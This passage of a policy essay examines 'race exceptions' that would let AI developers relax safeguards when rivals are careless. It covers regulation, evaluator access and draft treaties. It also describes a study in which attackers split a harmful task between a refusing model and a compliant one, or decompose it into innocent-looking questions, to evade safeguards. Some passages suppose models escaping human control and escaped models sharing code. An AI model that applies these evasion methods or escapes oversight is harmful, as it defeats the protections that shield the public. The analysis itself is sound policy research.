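| **End** | None stated | None stated | In effect none, once a comparable model is public | In effect none, as the baseline keeps rising |

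## Whether a company can know that its exception applies

A developer that wants to use a clause like OpenAI's needs facts about a rival that the rival may have good reasons to keep secret. According to Williams and colleagues, the developer must establish that the rival's model has crossed the same danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. They point out that the companies' frameworks do not explain how to establish any of these.

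All three findings have to be right. If each had a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 49% (1 − 0.8³).

### Is the rival's model as capable?

Overestimating the rival is the dangerous mistake, because the developer then lowers its safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, as Anthropic found in May 2025. For a rival's model, they may have only the rival's published results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

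If the rival has released the model, a developer can test it directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how developers compare a new model with one they have already assessed to infer which is riskier. The Forum is an industry body, and in 2025 its members were the same six companies whose frameworks compare their models with rivals'. The results of such comparisons depend on the test setup. OpenAI notes that a model's performance can change with its "harness", the software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. Two models with the same average score may also differ on the few steps of weapon-making that stop most novices.

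### Are its safeguards weaker?

The dangerous mistake at this step is to underestimate the rival's safeguards. A developer can see whether a rival's chatbot refuses a question, but not who reviews suspicious accounts, what the rival removed from its training data or how well it guards its model weights. Companies keep such details private for both security and commercial reasons. Two companies may also achieve equal protection by different methods, so the absence of a particular filter is weak evidence that a rival lacks an equivalent safeguard.

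Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. Without them, a company can hardly establish that a rival's safeguards are worse than its own.

### Which way the mistakes will lean

Williams and colleagues expect these errors to be biased toward too little caution rather than random, because companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals'. Competition strengthens both tendencies.

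Even a company with no such bias could misjudge its rivals if it watched many of them. Suppose Tarn honestly assesses ten competitors and acts on whichever looks most capable and least protected. That assessment is the one most likely to overstate the competitor's capabilities and understate its protections, for the same reason that the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Tarn could reduce this error by having a second team reassess that competitor without seeing the first team's results.

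### Would attackers simply use the other model?

The third step is easiest to defend for deliberate misuse. If Moss already offers a model that will help a terrorist, the terrorist does not need Tarn's. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for Tarn to relax its safeguards without adding to the risk:

- attackers know that Moss's model will help them,
- they can switch to it with little trouble, and
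- they gain nothing from using both models together.

They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Many attackers may never look for an obscure model, as in the earlier example of Tarn's popular product. Switching can also be hard, especially from a website to a model that the attacker has to download and run.

Both conditions are more likely to hold for a skilled group than for a novice. This matters because many danger thresholds concern help for novices. But the gap may be closing, since an ordinary AI assistant can now explain how to install another model or install it for the user.

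A public announcement can change the first condition. If Tarn declares that it is relaxing its safeguards because Moss's model gives dangerous help, it tells attackers where to get that help. OpenAI's clause allows OpenAI to leave out the rival's name, which avoids some of this harm but makes the claim harder to check.

### Using two models together

The main evidence against the third condition is an experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The paper imagines an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that accepts them. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless parts of the task to the capable model and the easy but harmful parts to the weaker one. The capable model never produces anything harmful, so its safeguards have nothing to block.

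In one test, the attacker wanted working software with a deliberate security flaw. Jones and colleagues used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3 wrote safe code, and a weaker model then edited in the flaw. Together, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time, while neither did better than about 3% alone. With help from Opus, Mistral 7B improved from 24% to 50%, but Mixtral 8x7B only from 25% to 31%.

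A second test used 130 hacking tasks that were harder to divide by hand. For each task, the weak model generated three harmless related tasks, the capable model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. With Mixtral as the weak model and Opus as the capable one, the success rate was 22%, compared with 11% for Mixtral alone.

These tests had weaknesses. An AI model, Claude 3 Opus, generated the tasks, and another, GPT-4, judged the results. Jones and colleagues also did not try hard to break the capable models' safeguards directly, which might have worked better than combining models. The models are now far out of date, but success generally rose when either model in a pair improved, so their age is no reason to think the problem has gone away.

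In "Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries" (2025), Davis Brown and colleagues found that splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions was still an effective attack. They recommended defences that examine a user's requests together instead of one at a time. A company can do this for its own users, but it can't see what they ask a rival's model.

The 2024 experiment did not test a race exception directly, because the capable model kept its safeguards throughout. Removing those safeguards would probably still help attackers, since even the best pair of models failed about half the time and dividing up a task takes effort. Someone could use the results to argue for relaxing safeguards, though, because they protect less when attackers can get around them with a second model. The experiment does show that comparing models one at a time can mislead, since Moss's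 model might be nearly harmless alone but dangerous alongside Tarn's.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument that attackers would use another model anyway does not apply to accidents, because people harmed by accident were not looking for an unsafe model. Williams and colleagues give bad health advice, help with suicide and "AI psychosis" as examples of harm that probably grows with the number of users. Suppose weak safeguards seriously harm one user in a million each year. Moss, with two million users, would harm two people a year. If Tarn, with 500 million users, relaxed its safeguards to match, it would harm another 500.

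The argument also fails for models that might escape human control, because each company adds to that risk. If Moss's model and Tarn's relaxed model each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%.

The two risks may not be independent. If both companies use the same flawed training method, their models may fail in the same circumstances. If the models always failed together, the chance of an escape would stay at 1%, but any escape would involve two models. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which could make them harder to control.

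A company could therefore reasonably write a race exception that covers weapons advice but not loss of control. OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction, and covers AI that speeds up AI research on the same terms as biology and cybersecurity.

### How standards erode

Even if a company gets all three steps right and relaxing its safeguards adds only a little risk, standards can still fall a long way if many companies do the same. They can fall suddenly, after one careless release, or gradually. A gradual decline may be harder to stop because no single change looks alarming.

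The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the slow version "risk creep". Suppose companies agree that an increase of less than 10% in total risk is not meaningful. Eight relaxations that each raise the risk by 9% would all pass this test, but together they would nearly double the risk (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99).

Measuring every increase from a fixed date would expose the accumulated risk, but the Forum also sees problems with fixed baselines. A company that kept to one could fall behind less careful rivals, and might be unable to continue without industry-wide standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A company could deal with this last problem by updating its baseline for everything except AI models. The first two problems are the usual argument for a race exception, and they do not reduce the accumulated risk.

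The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to compare them. Sharing would help a great deal with the second step. But the promise would not stop the baseline from falling, and it means little until someone decides whether the baseline is set by the best developer, the typical one or the worst.

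That choice matters because a relative standard can also push safety upwards. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement becomes the minimum for the next system. A race exception pushes safety downwards because it lets a company compare itself with a rival chosen for its weak safeguards.

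### Who pays if everyone relaxes

A company that lowers its safeguards because others have may still have to pay for the harm. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can say that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would have caused the cancer anyway. Some courts would hold every owner liable, much as the Minnesota court let a jury do with the merged fires.

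In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), Britain's House of Lords relaxed the usual rules of proof for asbestos cases. It let workers claim damages from employers who had wrongly exposed them to asbestos, even though the workers could not prove whose asbestos had caused their cancer.

A developer that had identified a danger, installed a safeguard and then removed it would also find it hard to call the harm unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, and the law varies between countries. But if a company publicly announced that it was using its exception, the announcement would be useful evidence against it in court, so its lawyers may prefer to reach the same result by quietly changing how it assesses risk.

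### When a safeguard is not worth its cost

Defenders of relaxing safeguards have a better argument than commercial pressure. Safeguards take up staff time and computing power and block some legitimate users. If a safeguard barely lowers the total risk, the same effort might save more lives elsewhere.

Suppose that after Moss's release there is a 2% chance each year of a biological attack that uses AI. Tarn's filters lower it to 1.98%. If the team that runs the filters screened orders for dangerous DNA instead, the chance would fall to 1.8%. Keeping the team on the filters would then leave everyone less safe than moving it, even if keeping the filters looked responsible.

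This argument is sound if the numbers are right, and a policy that could never allow for it would be wasteful. But it only justifies moving effort from one safety measure to another, and neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's 2024 footnote requires that. Under either, Tarn could remove the filters and move the team to its next product. A better clause would require Tarn to name the alternative, fund it first and show that it reduces more risk. Tarn might also save little by switching off filters it has already built. Strong safeguards may even recover part of their cost, since Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

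### What the frameworks leave unmeasured

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 of the companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used a scale from 0% to 100% and 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI came second with 33%, and the median was 18%.

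A few of the individual scores matter more for exceptions than the totals do. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users can trick a model into helping. Without such targets, companies have no common measure for deciding whose safeguards are weaker. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for tracking changes in outside risks, such as what attackers can do. A company would need to know about these changes to estimate total risk. None had stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and harm, so none had a figure for judging whether an increase was "meaningful".

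Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, which might catch a biased assessment of a rival. Stelling and colleagues also worry that when one company cuts back on safety, it lowers the standard for the rest, and they suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate.

The study covers only documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires, or may break it. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing its results. The scores also involve judgment, and they measure whether a framework describes a process, not how well the process works. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The study assessed Anthropic's policy before the 2026 revision.

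Stelling and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had no provision for using competitors' risks to justify releasing a model. Williams and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, quote a sentence from it that made the company's adoption of the protocols depend on what other developers did. These readings may be reconcilable, but if specialists can differ over a published policy, a company will find it much harder to judge safeguards that a rival keeps secret.

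### Could outside evaluators supply the evidence?

Companies could settle part of the first step by testing each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models to let the tests run, so the exercise showed more about how the models behaved than about how well each company protected them.

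Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a company, and they could see more because their access is similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. An embedded evaluator can check, for instance, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses a model. Rivals lack this kind of information at the second step.

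In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. METR will therefore have inside access to two leading rivals. However, its planned work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and the quality of the company's monitoring, not whether Anthropic's safeguards are stronger.

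OpenAI's programme also has limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Transluce has six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo has six people there for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the programme but found that it fell short of Altman's pledge. It also quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

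A short visit by evaluators to a rival is not enough for a race exception, because the rival can change its safeguards the week after they leave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It recommends that evaluators start with monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security controls on those agents, and the models' alignment. This minimum list does not include filters against weapons misuse, an obvious safeguard to relax under a race exception.

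Evaluators must also be independent if other companies are to act on their findings. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The letter calls for each company to have several evaluators, free to report where they disagree.

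In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. Companies could extend this method to race exceptions. Before relaxing a safeguard, Tarn would claim that Alder's protection against biological misuse was weaker than its own. An evaluator embedded at both companies would publish a yes or no, with a confidence level, and keep each company's methods secret from the other.

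Alder would have to agree to let the evaluators in. If its safeguards were strong, it would have a good reason to agree, because proof of their strength would stop Tarn from relaxing its own safeguards. A careless company would gain nothing by agreeing, and race exceptions are meant for cases where the rival is careless. If Alder refused, Tarn would have to decide whether to treat the refusal as proof that Alder's safeguards were weak. The naval powers faced a similar decision in 1938, when Japan would not describe its battleships. Tarn could avoid the decision only if Alder had published its model's weights, because anyone could then download the model and test what it will do.

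## Exceptions in laws, government accords and draft treaties

A government can require Alder to give evaluators access, which Tarn cannot do. It can also put both companies under the same rule, which removes much of the reason for a race exception at home. But it still cannot control developers abroad, and governments also race against each other.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control. Most leading developers comply through a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

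The central rule of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, but for the four dangers above it must use measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and add a safety margin. The EU's AI Office can read each company's unredacted framework.

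It is less clear whether a company may count rivals' models when it decides that a risk is acceptable. The Code covers risks "stemming from the model", so if Moss already offers the same dangerous help, Tarn could argue that hardly any risk stems from its own model. The Code also suggests that signatories study the capabilities of other models on the market, and it requires them to take what they learn into account when they estimate a risk, but it does not specify whether a dangerous rival model should raise or lower the estimate. Against Tarn's argument, a tier based on capability does not change when a rival releases a model, and the Code asks signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. The stricter reading, under which rivals' models do not make a risk acceptable, seems better, but a company's lawyers could make a respectable case for the looser one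 until the AI Office rules it out.

The Code explicitly exempts a model from every duty to secure it against theft if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. As in Google DeepMind's 2025 provision, the reasoning is that nobody needs to steal capabilities that are freely available. The Code is stricter about which models count for the comparison, since a model available only through a website does not qualify. But it removes the security duties entirely, while Google DeepMind only lowers the security level. The Code also leaves open whether a model is "inferior" if it is worse than the open one on average but better at virology. As long as the leading companies stay ahead of the best open models, the exemption will not cover their newest systems.

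The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation and some reporting for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model at once, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. A rival's model could serve as the reference if the company knew as much about it as about its own, including the weights. This works in the opposite direction from a race exception, because the reference has to be safe and a rival's carelessness is therefore a reason not to use its model. If the reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, whereas none of the companies' race exceptions has such a deadline.

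The Act itself also compares models with their rivals, because it defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model qualifies if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, because hundreds of models might otherwise pass it within a few years. Updating it is sensible for a small regulator, but a model could then drop out of the rules because rivals had overtaken it, even if it could still help a terrorist as much as before.

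The Act also has a true emergency exception, though not for these models. Article 46 lets a national authority approve a specific "high-risk" system, such as one used in policing or critical infrastructure, before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The approval is temporary, and the checks continue meanwhile. In the most urgent cases, police or rescue services may start using a system and request approval during or after use, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. These rules answer nearly all of the six questions, and the developer does not make the decision.

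### When the law tells a company to follow its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

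SB 53 has no exception based on what a company's rivals do. But it largely lets each company choose its own safeguards, so a company could write such an exception into the framework that the law requires it to follow. This raises the question of whether using that exception would be lawful.

Suppose Moss has released a model with weak safeguards and Tarn wants to lower one of its own.

| What Tarn does | Is it lawful under SB 53? |
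|---|---|
| Uses a written exception and meets its conditions | Probably, because Tarn is following its framework |
| Uses a written exception without meeting its conditions | No |
| Has no exception and lowers the safeguard anyway | No |
| Has no exception, so it rewrites the framework first | Probably, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| Lowers the safeguard but tells the public that nothing has changed | No, whatever the framework permits |

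The first two rows give companies a reason to write vague exceptions. If the clause applies when Tarn "believes" that a rival is careless, the attorney general would have to prove that Tarn did not believe it. If the clause requires Tarn to have "rigorously confirmed" this, as OpenAI's does, the attorney general can ask for the confirmation. A company that writes a precise exception therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague exception.

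The row about rewriting the framework may matter most. Tarn could change its framework one day, lower the safeguard the next and publish the new text four weeks later, so an exception would only spare it from having to amend the framework. The $1 million fine is also small. It is half a per cent of the $200 million Tarn stood to gain from an early release in the earlier example, although lawsuits and bad publicity could cost it far more.

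SB 53 sets a firmer baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. Tarn may therefore cite a textbook, but not Moss's chatbot, to show that information was already available. This stops developers from using each generation of models to raise the baseline for the next.

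The leading companies have kept their race exceptions out of the frameworks that SB 53 requires. OpenAI's required framework has no competitor clause, and Anthropic's is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law still covers the voluntary policies to some extent, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could be liable, for example, if it announced that it had kept its safeguards stronger than a rival's when it knew it had not.

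New York's RAISE Act was originally much stricter than California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and no clause in a company's framework could have overridden that ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An exception in a company's framework will probably have much the same effect in New York as in California.

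Even under the original wording, a company might have argued that its risk was reasonable because the whole industry took it. American courts have been wary of that argument since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In that case, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the east coast. They had missed the weather reports because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

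If the law only requires a company to follow its own framework, a written exception in that framework makes a departure lawful. The exception helps much less if the law sets its own standard. In the EU, Tarn would still have to show the AI Office that the remaining risk was acceptable, whatever exception it wrote.

### The White House Accord and the Paris declaration

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promises four layers of control:

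- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems,
- an internal team that checks these controls,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The account quotes or paraphrases most of the text and mentions no exception for rivals, foreign competition or national security. The signatories commit themselves "regardless of whether this is required of companies". As written, this is one of the least conditional promises the leading developers have made.

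The accord can be unconditional because it requires little that would put a company at a disadvantage in a race. A company has to look for problems and fix them, but the account describes no capability threshold at which it must wait and no duty to hold a model back while it makes the fixes. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Juan Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was more favourable, calling the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards self-regulation, though one that left other questions unanswered.

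The accord could still help with race exceptions. If all six companies had competent outside auditors, each would have more reason to believe that the others' safeguards worked. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they could use those meetings to settle whose safeguards are weaker before any company relaxes its own.

A second declaration followed in Paris on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not listed. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models and to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities "established or recognized". These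 commitments contain no race exception either. But if a national authority recognised a standard that contained an exception, a company could use the exception and still comply with the declaration.

### Bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives, but none had reached a floor vote (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

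Three proposals have received the most attention. The news site Transformer compared them in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The **FRONTIER Act**, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act** would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
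- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these main provisions depends on what a rival or a foreign country does. A developer that needed approval under the MONITOR Act to release a model would still need it even if a Chinese company had already released a similar one.

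However, a race exception could also arise through official discretion. An official with the power but not the duty to block a model could approve a doubtful one for fear of falling behind China, without invoking any waiver, and might never put the reason in writing. An explicit waiver would at least produce a record, particularly if it required a published finding and an expiry date. Congress has often written explicit waivers into sanctions laws, letting the president suspend a penalty after telling legislators that the national interest requires it.

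Secrecy would make an unannounced exception harder to spot. The US government reviews some models under a voluntary framework that follows from Executive Order 14409. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* criticises how little of that framework is public. It suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish the computing or capability level that triggers a review. Outsiders could then at least notice when a model above that level reached the market without being reviewed.

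Companies help to write these bills. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. If he is right, a duty to advocate regulation, like the one in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, needs to specify what that regulation must at least contain, because otherwise a company could satisfy the duty by promoting a law that suits its business.

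### The race argument between states

The case for a race exception is stronger for a country than for a company. A company that loses a race loses customers, but a country might face a hostile government with a decisive military advantage or the means to make its own repression permanent. The losing country could not appeal to a regulator or court with any power over the winner. Its restraint might also achieve nothing if the rival built the same system a few months later with less care. A government also answers to the people it would put at risk by holding back, which Walzer and Rawls both thought relevant.

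This argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If nobody yet knows how to control it, it matters much less who builds it first, and hurrying makes things worse for both countries. Most of the disagreement over pacing is about whether the greater danger is a rival building it first or nobody being able to control it, and how long it would take to make the danger of losing control small.

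In early November 2026, Reuters reported in "Trump says AI risks can be managed" that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Read literally, this condition would allow guardrails even if the country lost its lead or fell slightly behind. But nobody would enforce that reading. The president would decide what "far behind" meant, and the condition has no stated evidence requirement or end date. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

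In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps toward restraint in AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and committed Anthropic only to the first. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law might otherwise forbid such coordination. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard such an agreement would be to verify.

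In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would complete one whenever it began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access of an employee.
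4. **A speed limit.** A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Progress would be slow enough for safety work to keep up.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined procedure. None of these proposals excuses an American company because another American company is careless, but he does make an exception for competition from abroad. He rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep export controls on chips while talking to China.

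### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei hopes that slowing down will buy an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous, without costing the United States its lead. There is a limit to how much one country can slow down on those terms. Suppose it leads by *L* months and cuts its pace to a fraction *r* of what it was, while its rival carries on at full speed. The rival draws level after

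*L* / (1 − *r*) months.

When the lead runs out, the leader is exactly *L* months behind where it would have been, whatever the value of *r*. A complete pause uses up a six-month lead in six months, and half speed does so in twelve. Either way, dangerous models arrive six months later than they otherwise would have.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei wants one to two years. The estimate is too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too, and export controls could lengthen the lead. But if the pause needs to last two years and the lead is only six months, the United States must either accept being overtaken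 or get China to agree to pause too.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this its main objection. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown can make the risks very small. The group thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead. It supports the waiting period but estimates that, even if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

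### Pause, negotiate and resume only if talks fail

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if both the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. In that case, it would proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

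This is a race exception of the "unless" kind, and it is better designed than most. Restraint is the default and ends only if both conditions are met, and even then a duty to go as slowly as possible remains. The threat to race also gives China a reason to accept a deal, since it would know that refusing meant facing a competitor again. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, that sort of threat can sustain restraint.

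The weak point is that the talks could outlast the American lead. The ABM Treaty took two and a half years to negotiate. If the lead is six months, China could catch up by attending every meeting and agreeing to nothing, and it would be hard to show at any given moment that the talks had failed. "Seems determined" also requires a judgment about another government's intentions, which intelligence agencies often get wrong. A deadline would help. So would a short, verified freeze by both countries during the talks, because then neither would gain from delay.

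Supporters of Amodei's approach can reply that moving first is riskiest when trust is lowest. The AI Futures Project can answer that an offer to slow down means little from a country that is visibly speeding up.

### What the Chinese government has said

China's official statements give mixed evidence on whether it would agree. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declares that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. It also opposes exclusive blocs and attempts to hold other countries back, a clear reference to American export controls. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

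Chinese leaders have also warned about racing. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared disorderly competition between countries to a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and argued that a driver needs working brakes before stepping on the accelerator. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow, but neither leader attached conditions to it. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move.

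None of these Chinese statements reserves a right to drop safeguards because the United States has done so. But such an exception would have little to apply to, since China has not promised to hold back a dangerous model. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exclude a company's internal research and development. A negotiator could take the statements as an opening, but they don't prove that China would accept limits on training. China's objection to export controls also conflicts with Amodei's wish to keep them.

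### Exit, breach and verification in draft treaties

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the most detailed treaty for such a deal. The AI Futures Project calls it "Plan S". It would stop progress towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), possibly for decades.

The United States and China would lead through a two-member Executive Council, which could later admit others. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. The treaty would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

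Verification depends on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Members would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, move them to monitored sites, track new ones from the factory and check what they were being used for. The two governments could also verify each other's compliance independently, so neither would have to trust an international body. These checks are a great advantage over the naval treaties, whose members had to guess about Japan's battleships. Verification is much weaker for research, where the evidence is in people's heads and the draft relies on interviews and informants.

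The draft treats outside states very differently from how the naval treaties did. In 1938, treaty members were allowed to build bigger ships because an outside state had them. Under Plan S, members could not respond to an outside state's training run with their own. They would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, then disrupt the project if those failed, with force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for this, because a second battleship offsets the first, but a second uncontrolled AI only adds to the danger. However, enforcement could itself start a war, particularly if the target were a nuclear power that denied wrongdoing.

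The draft allows withdrawal under the "supreme interests" wording of the nuclear treaties but requires twelve months' notice instead of three or six. During that year the departing state has to help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards, and leaving does not protect it from their countermeasures. North Korea, by contrast, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with everything it had gained as a member. These terms would deter casual exits, but they might also discourage governments from joining a treaty they could leave only by giving up their AI chips.

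Members can relax the treaty more easily from within, by changing the training limits after it takes effect. Scher and colleagues deliberately let a small number of governments agree to such changes, because better algorithms will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more dangerous every year and the limits may have to fall. But the same two governments could also raise the limits together under commercial pressure, much as three naval powers raised their limits on battleships.

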